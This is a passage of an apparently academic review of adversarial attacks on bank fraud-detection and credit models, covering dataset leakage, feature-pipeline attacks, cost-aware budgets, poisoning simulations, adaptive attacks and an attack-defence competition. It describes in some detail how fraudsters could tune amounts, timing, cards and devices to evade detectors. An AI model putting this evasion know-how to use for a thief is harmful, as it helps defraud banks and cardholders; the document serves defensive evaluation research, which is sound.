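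The mistake also makes half of the test set fraudulent. A model that catches 99% of frauds and wrongly flags 1% of genuine payments has a precision of 99% on such a test set, but 14% at the real fraud rate of 0.17%. Researchers who use this kind of baseline measure an attack's damage against performance that the model never had. Zeng and colleagues avoided the problem by splitting the data first and giving more weight to the rare class during training.

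Repeated rows may cause a leak even after a correct split, because a random split can put one copy of a payment in the training data and another in the test data. According to the statistics published with the data of Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, each of the 28 transformed columns has 275,663 distinct values, 9,144 fewer than the number of payments. The identical count in every column suggests that whole rows repeat.

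Lending Club's records are much more informative because the fields have their real names. However, Simonetto and colleagues warn that many prepared versions contain information that became available only after the loan was granted, which makes defaults trivial to predict. They built their own version and removed every such field. The records also cover only loans that the company approved, so they leave out applicants whose lies were obvious enough for the lender to catch and anyone else the old screening rules turned away. A new defence would have to deal with these applicants too.

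The random splits in these tests also let a model train on payments made after the ones it has to classify. This probably inflates the scores of both defended and undefended models, but nobody knows whether it inflates them equally. Adversarial training prepares a model for small changes to the records it was trained on, and the following year's records may differ by more than that. Only tests that keep the time order, or that separate calm markets from stressed ones, can measure how such shifts affect the defence.

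Security researchers in other fields have made the same mistakes. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) examined 30 papers from the four leading security conferences for ten common errors. Two reviewers read each paper, and a third helped settle disagreements. Every paper had at least three of the errors. In 90% of the papers, the data did not properly represent the problem, at least in part, and 73% used information in training that would not be available in practice. More than half had an unsuitable threat model, and more than half relied on laboratory tests without discussing their practical limits. The papers covered subjects such as malware and network intrusion, so the percentages do not apply to banking. By these standards, FraudBench does well on its threat model and measures, but less well on time order and on how far its data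 represents present-day fraud.

One of their experiments shows how unrepresentative data can inflate a detector's results. They trained a malware detector on harmless apps from Google's app store and malicious apps from Chinese stores, and it caught 96.4% of the malware. When the malicious apps also came from Google's store, it caught only 84.6%, although accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%. The detector had partly learned to tell the stores apart, since the web address of Google's store was among the features it used most to recognise harmless apps. A fraud model trained on two days of payments from 2013, or on a simulator's output, could similarly learn patterns unrelated to fraud.

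Arp and colleagues add that a public dataset becomes a less reliable test the more it is used. Researchers learn its peculiarities and design methods that suit it, so knowledge of the test data gets into the models even when every study splits its data correctly. They recommend adding tests on more recent data from the same field. The Fraud Detection Handbook counts about 1,500 papers on machine learning for card fraud in 2020 alone and describes the 2013 data as widely used in that research. Many of the methods that evaluators now compare therefore come from a field that has had years to adapt its methods to the same 492 frauds.

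## Tests that carry the attack through a bank's feature pipeline

The laboratory attacks edit a model's inputs directly, but a thief can influence engineered features only by choosing when, where and how to pay.

Melo, Bravo and colleagues give an example in *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (2023). Payments on a card total 1,200 over the past hour, including the current payment of 100. If the thief pays 50 instead, the hourly sum becomes 1,150. The table extends the example by assuming that the 1,200 came from five payments, the card's only ones that day.

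| What the thief does | Sum, last hour | Payments, last 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Pays 100 as planned | 1,200 | 5 |
| Pays 50 instead | 1,150 | 5 |
| Waits two hours, then pays 100 | 100 | 5 |
| Pays 100 with a fresh card | 100 | 1 |

The thief cannot bring the hourly sum below 1,100 without waiting or changing cards, because the four earlier payments have already happened. An attack that edits the feature directly could set it to 900. Another card might have an hourly sum of 900, so a rule that checks each record by itself would find nothing wrong. Some edits fit no possible history, such as setting the hourly sum higher than the daily sum.

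Counts are harder to change. An attacker would have to move seven other payments into the window to raise the 24-hour count from 5 to 12. Each of those payments is also used to calculate a merchant's totals and other features, so moving it changes the records of other payments. A mutability mask like FraudBench's cannot represent these links between records.

### Feedzai's method

Most of Melo's team worked at Feedzai, which sells fraud detection software. Their method, attack propagation, changes only the raw fields of a payment and then computes the engineered features the pipeline would have produced from them.

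The study used private data from a payment processing network, with about 250 features that experts had designed for a production system. It kept only online payments, about 34 million, of which 1.2%, or roughly 400,000, were fraudulent. FraudBench's test on real card payments had ten or so frauds. The first ten weeks of data were used for training, the next four for validation and the last six for testing.

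The attack can change a payment's amount, time, location, network address and card. A program makes these changes in a fixed order and updates the engineered features as it goes. Some updates are exact, such as those to a sum, where the program subtracts the old amount and adds the new one. When the card changes, the program copies the details of another card in the data and resets the features that depend on the card's history.

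Changing a payment's time is harder, because it alters which earlier payments fall inside each window. Recomputing every window for every attempted attack would take too long, so Melo and colleagues estimate the result in two ways. For busy groups, such as all of a large shop's payments in the past month, they look up the feature's average value at the new hour. For sparse groups, such as one card's payments, they train a regression model to predict how each feature changes after a delay. They train it on payments shifted by a minute to a week, for which they computed the correct features in full.

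The attack then searches for the combination of changes that lowers the fraud score most within a budget. The best method they found tries a range of values for every raw field, keeps the single best change and repeats. To build the defence, they replace 5% of the frauds in the training data with altered versions, continue training the model and attack it again. They stop when the model's performance under attack no longer improves.

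The budget is a total cost in points, which Melo and colleagues set after interviewing fraud experts.

| Change to the payment | Cost in points |
|---|---|
| Network address | 3 |
| Location | 4 |
| Time | up to 18 |
| Amount | up to 26 |
| New card of the same type | 33 |
| New card with all details different | 49 |

Making all the largest changes together uses 100 points. A budget of 30 rules out a new card, while a budget of 65 allows one. Melo and colleagues describe the point values as illustrative, and some have odd consequences. The points for a delay grow with the logarithm of its length in milliseconds, so waiting a minute uses about 10 points and waiting a week uses 18, although a real thief would probably hardly mind waiting a minute.

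The costs for changing amounts are more plausible, and they allow much larger changes than the usual perturbation budget. The attack may reduce a payment to as little as 2% of its original value. If the formula uses the same constant throughout, asking for €30 instead of €900 uses about 23 points of a 30-point budget.

### How much the defence helped

The undefended model was a set of decision trees built with LightGBM, a method similar to XGBoost. Melo and colleagues measured its performance by partial AUC, the area under the ROC curve where the model flags at most 1% of genuine payments. They rescaled this area so that a perfect model scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.005. The undefended model scored 0.42 on unaltered frauds and caught 58% of them at the 1% limit.

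Moderate attacks lowered the undefended model's partial AUC by about 30%, from 0.42 to roughly 0.29. The most aggressive attacks made the model no better than random guessing. Adversarial training prevented most of this damage, but it lowered partial AUC on unaltered frauds by 4% to 7%, to about 0.39 to 0.40. These percentages measure how well the models rank payments, not how much money is lost or saved.

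The trade-off is worthwhile only if enough thieves adapt. Partial AUC is an average over the frauds, so the scores for altered and unaltered frauds can be averaged, weighted by each group's share. On a scale where the undefended model scores 100 on unaltered frauds, it scores 70 on altered ones, and the defended model scores 93 to 96 on unaltered ones. Even on the generous assumption that the attack does not lower the defended model's score, the defence improves the overall score only if more than about 13% to 23% of frauds come from thieves who adapt in this way. Melo and colleagues have no data on that share.

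In a sense, even the unaltered frauds are attacks, because real thieves committed them and many were presumably trying to get past a fraud system already. The altered versions add a further round of adaptation that the testers imagined. For future work, Melo and colleagues suggest the better test of training the defence on data from before a known change in fraudsters' behaviour and testing it on data from afterwards.

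Their search also has access to the model's exact score and can try many versions of the same payment, advantages that thieves lack. In one comparison, 500 random attempts per fraud got between 20% and 80% of frauds past the undefended model, depending on the budget. The results therefore describe a well-informed attacker with realistic control over the payment.

The estimated features are a limited weakness, because Melo and colleagues removed the poorly estimated ones from the model with no significant drop in its performance on ordinary payments. But they therefore tested a simplified version of the production model, without the features whose response to a change of time was hardest to predict. They also do not report recomputing the features in full for the successful attacks. Doing so for a few thousand payments would show how many attacks still succeed with the features the real pipeline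 would produce.

The sample contains every card with a fraud but only 5% of the other cards, so genuine payments on defrauded cards are overrepresented twentyfold relative to those on other cards. A threshold that flags 1% of genuine payments in this sample could therefore flag a different share in the bank's full traffic.

Nobody outside the company can check such details without the data. Lunghi and colleagues describe confidentiality as a general obstacle to sharing results in fraud research, and they found few studies of attacks on fraud systems. Still, Melo and colleagues give good evidence that adversarial training can work for tree models on a realistic set of features, and the loss of performance they report on ordinary payments is more useful than the figures from most laboratory tests.

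### Budgets in money

A budget of 30 points means little to a bank. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, propose measuring attacks in money. Their attacker's profit is

$$u = g(x) - \sum_i c_i(x_i, x'_i)$$

where $g(x)$ is the gain if the payment $x$ gets through, and $c_i$ is the cost of changing feature $i$ from $x_i$ to $x'_i$. The attacker goes ahead only if the profit is at least some minimum, $\tau$. Every payment therefore has its own budget, $g(x) - \tau$.

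In one test on the IEEE-CIS data, a thief can change the device type for an assumed $0.10, the email domain for $0.20 and the payment card type for $20, the price of a stolen card on criminal marketplaces. The thief gains the amount of the payment. If the thief wants at least $10 profit, a $25 payment leaves $15 to spend, which is enough for a new device type and email domain but not a new card. A $2,000 payment leaves $1,990. A test with one fixed budget allows the same spending on both payments, though a bank would lose far more from the second.

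Kireev and colleagues attacked a logistic regression, decision trees and a neural network called TabNet. With a budget of $10, the attack succeeded on an average of 45% of correctly classified records. That budget is too small for a new card, so these attacks probably cost well under a dollar each. The success rate rose to 57% with $30 and 68% with no limit. The last increase is puzzling because all three changes together cost $20.30, which the $30 budget already covers. The data may split the card type into several fields, with a separate charge for each.

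They also trained a model without the three features that the attacker could change. No attack in the test can affect this model, and on IEEE-CIS it was 68.5% accurate, compared with 75.5% for a model with all the features and 50% for guessing. A defence that lowers accuracy by more than seven points is therefore worse than deleting the three features. Adversarial training against an attacker with a fixed budget of $30 did worse than deleting them.

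The choice of budget mattered even more for home loan applications. Kireev and colleagues gave every application the same budget during adversarial training, then tested the model against attackers who sought a profit. This defence hardly helped, and with an assumed budget of $4,000 it sometimes increased the attackers' profit. One possible reason is that the training was aimed as much at protecting small loans as large ones. When they set the budget by each loan's value, the defence worked against both kinds of attacker.

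The profits are not believable as forecasts. On the loan data, the average successful attack earned between $400,000 and $600,000 because Kireev and colleagues count the whole loan as gain. They also chose features that do not depend on one another, so a thief who changes the card type changes only that entry. In Melo and colleagues' test, the same change would reset the card's entire history. Kireev and colleagues set a more meaningful budget, but Melo and colleagues model the payment more realistically.

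The defender doesn't need to know the attacker's costs exactly, as long as the estimates aren't too high. A model that withstands an attacker with low costs also withstands one who pays more for the same changes. But the two teams disagree about the most important cost, that of a new card. Kireev and colleagues make it 200 times as expensive as a new device type. Melo and colleagues make it 11 times as expensive as a new network address. They note that thieves often have several stolen cards, and a thief with a hundred may treat the next one as nearly free.

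Some recent evidence suggests that the order in both cost tables may be wrong. *TRIDENT-Seq* (2026), a study of a model that learns from sequences of payments, analyses 2,880 histories that reviewers had labelled. In one cluster, made up mostly of people trying to evade controls, the median wait between the system's response and the next attempt was 4.8 minutes, against 22.8 hours outside the cluster and its surroundings. About 96% of the retries in the cluster were at the same merchant, compared with 71% elsewhere.

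*TRIDENT-Seq* describes one history in detail, in which the person switched to a new card after the first rejection but kept the same device and internet address. After the second rejection, the person changed both the card and the device. An attacker who followed either cost table would have started with the changes that have the lowest listed costs. One history cannot establish a general order, but a bank could count such sequences in its own records and base its costs on the counts. The short waits also suggest that thieves respond to each rejection, which a test that alters one payment at a time cannot represent.

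### Repeated frauds against a copy of a bank's system

Researchers at the Polytechnic University of Milan have simulated longer campaigns. In *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, Carminati, Santini and colleagues (2020) studied an attacker who cannot see the bank's model and trains a substitute, using it to prepare frauds that should also get past the real one. In later work from the university, the bank retrains its model, so each fraud the bank accepts also poisons the next version.

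*AdvBench*, Biarese's master's thesis from the academic year 2022–23, gives the fullest account of such a test. Biarese used two sets of online transfers from a large Italian bank, with 571,712 transfers from 2012–13 and 471,787 from 2014–15. The software computes sums, counts, averages and standard deviations over periods from an hour to a year, grouped by fields such as the recipient's account, the recipient's country and the sender's internet address.

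The attacker has access to victims' accounts and some of their past transfers but can choose only the amount and time of each fraud. When an attack changes the amount or time, the program recomputes the engineered features from the victim's history. The attacker first tries each fraud on a substitute model and submits only those that the substitute accepts. The bank retrains its model every two weeks, and the simulation lasts eight weeks.

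Biarese varied how much the attacker knows. The least informed attacker trains the substitute on the older dataset and knows only some of the victims' past transfers. A better-informed one also knows which features the bank's model uses, and the best-informed attacker has the model itself. For each type of model, the table gives its performance before the attacks and the largest average sum stolen across all the attack methods and strategies tried.

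| Bank's model | Frauds caught before the attack | Genuine transfers flagged | Most stolen, little knowledge | Most stolen, features known | Most stolen, full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.8% | 0.15% | €3.81m | €5.33m | €6.26m |
| Random forest | 67.5% | 0.11% | €3.77m | €4.42m | €5.39m |
| Neural network | 79.7% | 1.53% | €0.23m | €0.44m | €3.54m |
| Logistic regression | 58.5% | 3.18% | €0.74m | €0.66m | €3.29m |
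| Support vector machine | 63.4% | 3.55% | €0.92m | €0.80m | €1.41m |

The random forest also combines many decision trees, while the support vector machine separates the two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. The two tree models appear by far the least secure, but they also flag far fewer genuine transfers. At the 2014–15 average of about 3,100 transfers a day, XGBoost would raise about 5 false alarms a day, the neural network 48 and the support vector machine 111. A bank could catch more frauds with XGBoost by lowering its threshold until it also raised 48 false alarms a day. Biarese's figures do not show which model would then lose less money.

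The neural network's apparent strength also depends on secrecy. An attacker with full knowledge stole fifteen times as much from it as one with little knowledge, compared with about 1.6 times as much from XGBoost. A bank that chose the neural network based on the first column of losses would be relying on nobody finding out how it works.

More knowledge sometimes seems to make the attacker do worse. The largest amount stolen from the support vector machine fell from €0.92 million to €0.80 million when the attacker learned which features the model used. An attacker could ignore the extra information, so the fall doesn't measure the value of knowledge. Biarese averaged only three runs of each simulation, and the better-informed attacker also used a different threshold for deciding which frauds to submit. Either could explain the difference.

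The thesis shows why an attack success rate can mislead. Against XGBoost, a cautious attacker with little knowledge and a simple gradient method got 98% of submitted frauds accepted but stole only about €50,000. With a method that uses no gradients, the attacker got 92% accepted and stole €2.3 million. The attacker's substitute model had approved only 15% of the frauds prepared for submission with the gradient method, compared with 93% of those prepared without gradients. A tester who reported only the share of submitted frauds accepted would rank the two attacks in the wrong order.

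The sums of money are less realistic than the bank data behind them. Only 0.124% of the 2014–15 transfers, about 585, were fraudulent. Biarese added artificial frauds to reach 1%, so about seven out of eight frauds in that dataset are artificial. The 2012–13 data had no frauds before this step. The bank's model and the least informed attacker's substitute model therefore learned about fraud mostly from examples generated by the same program. As a result, the substitute probably predicts the bank model's decisions better than a real criminal's would.

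The simulated customers also never report fraud or run out of money, so a campaign against a victim ends only when the bank's model flags a fraud. In practice, some people would notice thousands of euros missing and call the bank, which would stop the thefts and correct the labels before retraining. The totals are therefore better suited to comparing attacks than to estimating a bank's losses. They also do not show how much of the damage comes from poisoning, because Biarese did not run the same campaigns against a model that the bank never retrains.

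Even comparisons between attacks depend on details of the simulation. Ventura's thesis from the previous academic year, *Improving Poisoning Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, simulated campaigns against 15 victims and eight types of model. An attacker with full knowledge and a cautious strategy stole between about €975,000 and more than €2.5 million through transfers within Italy. Monti's earlier attack had taken at most €750,000 from 30 victims in the same setting. Ventura's attacker could control more features of each transfer and prepared the frauds differently. A bank that had tested its model only against Monti's attack would have underestimated the possible loss several times over.

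Transfers abroad were much harder to hide. In the same setting, Ventura's attacker stole €70,000 to €175,000 through them, less than the €220,000 that Monti's attacker could reach. A single total for all transfers would not show that the newer attack was possibly weaker on transfers abroad but stronger on the rest.

These theses measure attacks on undefended systems. In *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, Paladini, Monti and colleagues (2023) also tested a defence, using two real bank datasets. Before any attack takes place, they train the model to recognise evasive transactions, and they report that this reduced the money stolen by up to 100%. That figure is for the most favourable case, and a bank would also need to know the usual reduction and how many more genuine transfers the defended model flags. The researchers also found that the poisoning attack worked even when the attacker knew very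 little about the bank's system, so secrecy alone is weak protection.

### Altered frauds sent to a working system

A tester with access to a bank's own system does not have to imitate its feature pipeline. In *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021) submitted altered frauds to a fraud detection system in commercial use. They assumed the attacker had the training data but did not know the model type, and they prepared the frauds using a substitute model.

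Cartella and colleagues first developed their method on public data, including 1,000 German loan applications. An XGBoost model caught 82 of the risky applications in the test set, and three standard attacks from a widely used software library failed on all of them. They failed because the library stopped each attack as soon as the model's risk score fell below 0.5, but this model rejected any application that scored above 0.192. The library therefore counted many applications as successful attacks before changing anything. Once the researchers set the correct threshold, all three attacks succeeded on all 82 applications. A tester who ran the library unchanged could have wrongly concluded that the model was completely secure.

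They then limited which fields the attacker could change and made the attacks avoid fields that a human reviewer would probably check. For one attack, the second step reduced changes to such fields from 592 to 214 across the 82 applications. This is a better use of distance than limiting every field equally, because it reflects what might expose the attacker. But its value depends on knowing what reviewers check, which Cartella and colleagues had to assume for the German data.

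One of their examples also shows how easily a list of editable fields can include one that the lender can check. Changing only the status of the applicant's current account turned a rejection into an acceptance. A lender that holds the account already knows its status, and another lender could ask for a statement.

Cartella and colleagues tested the commercial system with 44 altered frauds. The system gave 35 of them a lower risk score than the original versions. It accepted six (13.6%) without human review. With so few frauds, the 95% confidence interval for this acceptance rate runs from about 5% to 27%.

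The attack had to work on a model that its makers had not copied, with whatever features and rules the company used. The six acceptances show that success against a substitute can carry over to a real system, though at a much lower rate than the perfect scores on the public data. Cartella and colleagues do not say how many of the 44 frauds the system would have accepted unaltered or with random changes, so the 13.6% cannot be credited entirely to the attack. They kept the application secret to protect the company, and tested no defence on it.

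## Tests against attackers who learn and adapt

Cartella and colleagues submitted a fixed set of 44 frauds prepared in advance. A real thief whose payment fails can change something and try again, and one who knows the defence can plan around it from the start. An attack designed with this knowledge is called an adaptive attack. Tests with adaptive attackers are harder to run and often reverse the result of a simpler test.

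### Why a fixed set of attacks flatters a defence

The toy fraud model from the first section shows the problem. Suppose the bank tries to protect it by rounding both features to the nearest 0.05 before scoring. A tiny change to the amount now usually leaves the rounded value, and therefore the score, unchanged. The gradient is zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. The fraudulent payment's score stays at 0.525, above the threshold, and a tester who ran the standard attack would report a perfect defence.

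An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when choosing a direction. The first two steps of 0.01 don't change the score, because 0.38 and −1.18 still round to 0.40 and −1.20. The third step takes the features to 0.37 and −1.17, which round to 0.35 and −1.15, and the score drops to 0.463. The undefended model gave 0.488 after the same three steps, so the rounding helped the attacker in this case.

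*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) used three techniques for getting past useless gradients to defeat seven of the nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Researchers responded by testing their defences against adaptive attacks, and by 2020 nearly all of them did. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues then got past all thirteen recent defences they examined, most of which gave no protection at all.

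The original testers had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the ones they replaced. But they had to study each defence separately, and they concluded that nobody can automate this work. They also found that many defences combined with adversarial training did worse than adversarial training alone. If the attack used in training is too weak to find the harmful changes, the model doesn't learn to resist them.

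The thirteen defences were chosen to illustrate different ideas, so the result does not estimate how many defences fail in general. None of them was designed for financial records. But *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a persistent cycle of new defences and adaptive attacks that break them. It treats adversarial training as an exception that has held up in tests, although the protection does not carry over from one threat model to another.

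### What a card thief can see and change

Tramèr and colleagues gave their attackers full knowledge of the model. Lunghi and colleagues assume a much less informed thief, and divide each payment into three groups of features:

$$x = (x_c,\; x_k,\; x_u)$$

The thief controls $x_c$, which includes the amount. The thief knows $x_k$ but cannot change it; this group includes the card's fixed details. The thief cannot see the last group, $x_u$, which includes the card's earlier payments. The thief looks at $x_k$, chooses $x_c$ and submits the payment. The bank uses all three groups to score the payment, and the thief learns only whether it went through.

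In this threat model, the thief may know how the bank builds its features but not the parameters of the trained model, which change over time. Lunghi and colleagues defend this assumption against security researchers' usual objection that secrets leak. They argue that a skilled attacker could obtain almost any secret once, but could hardly do so often enough to threaten the whole system. They make the same argument for assuming that the thief cannot see a victim's past transactions. Carminati and colleagues had assumed that the attacker reads those transactions with malware, which takes far more work than copying a card. A doctoral thesis that models fraudsters' behaviour from industrial data (Lunghi, 2025) also finds that fraudsters know little about the cards they steal.

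A thief may lose a card with each attempt, so he has to choose between repeating what worked last time and trying something that might work better. Many attacks on image models send a long series of queries to alter one picture, which would lose the thief too many cards. But a fraudulent payment doesn't have to resemble any particular genuine one, because people check so few payments.

In their 2023 paper, Lunghi and colleagues add that the thief's feedback is unreliable, because the bank may accept a payment and still block the card later. A thief with unlimited cards could avoid this problem by using each card once. The paper does not establish how many cards a thief would need to become a serious threat, but a test could measure this.

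### Letting a program learn from each decision

FRAUD-RLA simulates a thief with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually favours the ones that earn a reward. The program receives a reward of 1 for an accepted payment and 0 for a blocked one, and it starts with no data about genuine payments. Lunghi and colleagues compared this attack with mimicry, a simpler one that copies the typical values of genuine payments from a sample.

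The main test used payments from the Fraud Detection Handbook's simulator. A random forest caught 82% of ordinary frauds and a neural network caught 81%. The table shows the percentage of attacks that each model accepted, averaged over all attempts up to that point. The mimicry columns show the best result from several versions of that attack.

| Hidden from the thief | Forest, first 300 | Forest, first 4,000 | Forest, mimicry | Network, first 300 | Network, first 4,000 | Network, mimicry |
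|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 | 75 | 86 | 72 | 89 | 90 |
| Terminal's history | 12 | 53 | 57 | 64 | 91 | 60 |
| Customer's history | 32 | 74 | 66 | 79 | 92 | 75 |
| Both histories | 24 | 28 | 26 | 80 | 97 | 33 |

The last row is closest to an ordinary card thief's position. The random forest accepted 28% of the attacks and the neural network 97%, although a bank comparing their recall on ordinary frauds would have seen almost no difference. The forest already missed 18% of ordinary frauds, so the attacker gained only about ten percentage points from 4,000 attempts at learning. In a test using mimicry alone, the neural network would have looked tolerable, accepting 33% of the attacks.

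Few thieves have 4,000 cards, but they would need far fewer to succeed against the neural network. It accepted about 240 of the first 300 attempts and blocked 60, while the forest accepted 72 and blocked 228. If the thief loses a card with every block, that is four successful frauds per lost card against the network and about one for every three lost cards against the forest. A bank could compare these ratios with the price of stolen cards, which it cannot do with a robust PR-AUC.

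Oddly, the neural network did worse when the thief controlled fewer values. Perhaps the attacking program learned faster because it had fewer values to choose. Lunghi and colleagues don't explain the gap between the two models, and it may depend on details of how they trained the models.

Half of the payments in the data were fraudulent, as in Hayat and Magnier's experiment, so the forest's 95% precision is much higher than it would be in use. The forest must have flagged about 4.3% of genuine payments, far more than investigators could check. A bank would need a much higher threshold, which would let more frauds through with or without an attack, so 28% is probably too low for a forest in use.

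Other simplifications make the attacker's task easier. The system's only hand-written rule rejects payments with values among the most extreme 10% in the training data, whereas real rules also limit how often a card can be used. The program learns the true outcome at once, and the bank never retrains its model during the 4,000 attempts. Lunghi and colleagues acknowledge that the tests omit frequency limits, delayed feedback and categorical features such as the type of shop. They present FRAUD-RLA as a tool for assessing systems rather than an attack that would work on them without changes.

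The forest's good result also didn't carry over to the 2013 card data, where the forest accepted between 64% and 91% of attacks. The thief's control in that test is artificial, because the researchers chose at random which obscured columns the thief could set. Even so, a bank shouldn't infer from the simulated payments that random forests are safe in general.

### Adding purchases to a client's history

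Some banks use neural networks that read a client's whole sequence of purchases. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records*, Fursov, Morozov and colleagues (2021) attacked such models using data from three financial institutions. The models predicted a client's age group, whether the client would leave the bank, or whether the client would default on a loan. None of them detected fraud, and only the loan default model gives a client an obvious reason to cheat.

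A client cannot change past purchases but can make new ones, so some attacks only add purchases to the end of the history. The attacker trains a substitute model on 35% of the data, while the bank's model is trained on the other 65%. In the credit test, the attacker added six purchases to histories that averaged 268.

| What the attacker used to choose the purchases | Share of credit decisions that stayed the same |
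|---|---|
| The bank's own model | 14% |
| A substitute of the same design | 44% |
| A substitute of a different design | 64% |

The last figure comes from a test on a different target network, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that much of the danger depends on the attacker guessing the right kind of model. Fursov and colleagues write that changing an average of two transactions fools a model at least 80% of the time, but in their tests with a substitute model, the success rate comes near that on only one of the four datasets.

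In a separate test on age prediction, limiting the price of an added purchase made little difference, because the model relied mostly on the type of shop. Spending limits like those of Kireev and colleagues would hardly restrain an attacker who can buy something cheap in the right type of shop.

Fursov and colleagues tried two defences. They retrained a model on about 15,000 attacked histories, after which it resisted most of the attacks. They also trained a detector to distinguish attacked histories from genuine ones, and it was right 97% to 100% of the time when the attacker had added purchases at the end. Both defences did badly against an attack that replaced existing purchases with plausible ones, where the detector was right only 42% to 66% of the time. This failure matters less in practice because a client cannot replace existing purchases.

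The detector's success may matter less too, because half of the histories in its test were attacks. If only one history in 1,000 were an attack, a detector with 98.8% accuracy on both attacks and genuine histories, the figure from one of the credit tests, would be right in only about one alert in 13. Fursov and colleagues also trained and tested the detector on the same kinds of attack. They report no attack that tried to fool the model and the detector together, which would be the first thing to try given the experience of Tramèr and colleagues.

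### A competition between attackers and defenders

A team that tests its own defence has little reason to try hard to break it. In *Designing an attack-defense game*, Zaytsev, Kovaleva and colleagues (2023) assigned attack and defence to different people. They released records of bank clients with at least 300 transactions each, about 4% of whom had defaulted on a loan. Attackers could change up to ten transactions per client, and had to keep each amount within the normal range for that type of shop.

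The organisers ranked attacks by how far they lowered the AUC. They ranked defences by the harmonic mean of the AUC on ordinary data, $A$, and the AUC on attacked data, $B$:

$$H = \frac{2AB}{A+B}$$

A model with an AUC of 0.70 on ordinary data and 0.25 under attack scores 0.37, below the plain average of 0.475. A team therefore couldn't make up for a collapse under attack by doing well on ordinary clients.

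In the first phase, 58 participants attacked a neural network with full access to it, and 42 tried to protect the same network from a simple attack the organisers had written. The best attackers lowered the AUC from about 0.69 to 0.25, and Zaytsev and colleagues estimate that somebody who obtains a bank's model might need only two weeks to do this. The ten best participants from each side then competed in a two-round tournament, in which the attackers did not know the models. Their attacks lowered the AUC by only about 0.05 on average, and neither side improved much further in the second round.

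The defenders' best score in the first phase was 0.72, higher than the original model's AUC on ordinary data. A single team that tested its defence only on the known attack would have published that score. But when the defenders faced other people's attacks in the tournament, they scored close to the organisers' simple baseline defence.

The organisers also ranked the attacks using records whose results they kept secret until the end, and nearly every attacker did worse on these than on the public leaderboard. The attackers had overfitted to the public half of the test data through repeated submissions, just as researchers can overfit a method to a public dataset.

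After the competition, Zaytsev and colleagues tested the leading models against a range of attacks. Most of these attacks don't use gradients. They try many replacement transactions and keep the ones that most reduce a guiding model's score. The table gives AUCs. The boosting models are tree models similar to XGBoost.

| Model | No attack | Ten random changes | Search guided by the original network | Search guided by the single boosting model | Lowest under any attack |
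|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original neural network | 0.704 | 0.701 | 0.396 | 0.692 | 0.334 |
| Network averaged over nine random samples of the history | 0.713 | 0.719 | 0.705 | 0.711 | 0.698 |
| Single boosting model | 0.742 | 0.727 | 0.719 | 0.378 | 0.378 |
| Five boosting models | 0.752 | 0.746 | 0.747 | 0.535 | 0.535 |
| Boosting models with a filter | 0.753 | 0.746 | 0.756 | 0.716 | 0.715 |

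The last two rows show the winning team's methods. Three of the five boosting models use only features that the attacker cannot change. The filter is another model. It removes transactions that look altered, and the rest go to the boosting models.

The original network and the single boosting model each collapse when the attacker uses that same model to search for changes. When the attacker searches with the other model, each does little worse than it does under ten random changes. Few of the tests in earlier sections include random changes for comparison, and without them a drop from 0.742 to 0.719 might look like a successful attack. Zaytsev and colleagues conclude that keeping the model secret is the most effective defence.

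The filter's 0.715 is harder to judge, because none of the attacks used the filtered model's own scores to guide the search, the method that ruined the undefended models, and the filter had been trained on some of the attacks. The averaged network was tested against a gradient attack on itself, but its random samples make each gradient unreliable. Tramèr and colleagues describe the standard remedy, averaging the gradient over many random draws, but Zaytsev and colleagues don't mention using it. Both defences look good while the model stays secret, but a bank can't learn from this test what would happen after a leak.

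The rules also gave attackers some powers that borrowers lack. Attackers could alter past transactions, and they earned points for making reliable clients look risky, as in Baviskar's test.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that researchers spend too much effort on attackers who hardly exist. They searched a database of more than 1,600 reported AI failures and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". They also went through about 4,600 of the web pages that a security company's phishing detector could not classify confidently in July 2022 to find 100 that might be adversarial examples. These used simple tricks, such as blurring or cropping a company's logo or altering its name.

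This is good evidence that simple tricks are common and sometimes work, but weaker evidence that sophisticated attacks are rare, because the sample contained only pages the detector was uncertain about. A page that fooled the detector completely would have received a confident verdict and never reached the analysts. When Apruzzese and colleagues presented the paper in 2023, they said they could not yet prove the claim in its title.

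Their argument about the resources an attack requires seems stronger. An attacker will normally choose the working method that takes the fewest resources, including the attacker's own time. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past seven detectors, the winning team of two used 320 queries but took 42 days. The third-placed entrant, working alone, used 608 queries and finished in 12 days. A researcher who counted only queries would rate the slower attack as more efficient. The query count does matter to a card thief, who may lose a card with each query, but a thief who spends six weeks on one bank also gives up other thefts.

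The model is also only one of several obstacles an attacker faces. Facebook's spam defences check for automated activity, then for fake or stolen accounts, then for unusual behaviour, and finally check the content itself. A spammer who is blocked usually can't tell which layer was responsible. A test that attacks only the content classifier omits most of the defences a spammer has to get past.

The usual reply is that a defence shouldn't depend on attackers staying unsophisticated, and that a test of the worst case covers every weaker attacker as well. If $D(\mathcal{S})$ is the greatest damage that any change in the set $\mathcal{S}$ can do, then

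$$D(\mathcal{S}_{\text{thief}}) \le D(\mathcal{S}_{\text{test}}) \quad \text{whenever} \quad \mathcal{S}_{\text{thief}} \subseteq \mathcal{S}_{\text{test}}$$

This is correct, but many published tests don't meet its conditions. The test has to include every change the thief can make, and a small perturbation budget excludes large changes, such as asking for much less money. The tester also has to find the change that does the most damage. An attack program finds a harmful change but not necessarily the worst one, so its result is only a lower limit on $D(\mathcal{S}_{\text{test}})$. Tramèr and colleagues showed in thirteen cases how far below the true value that result can be.

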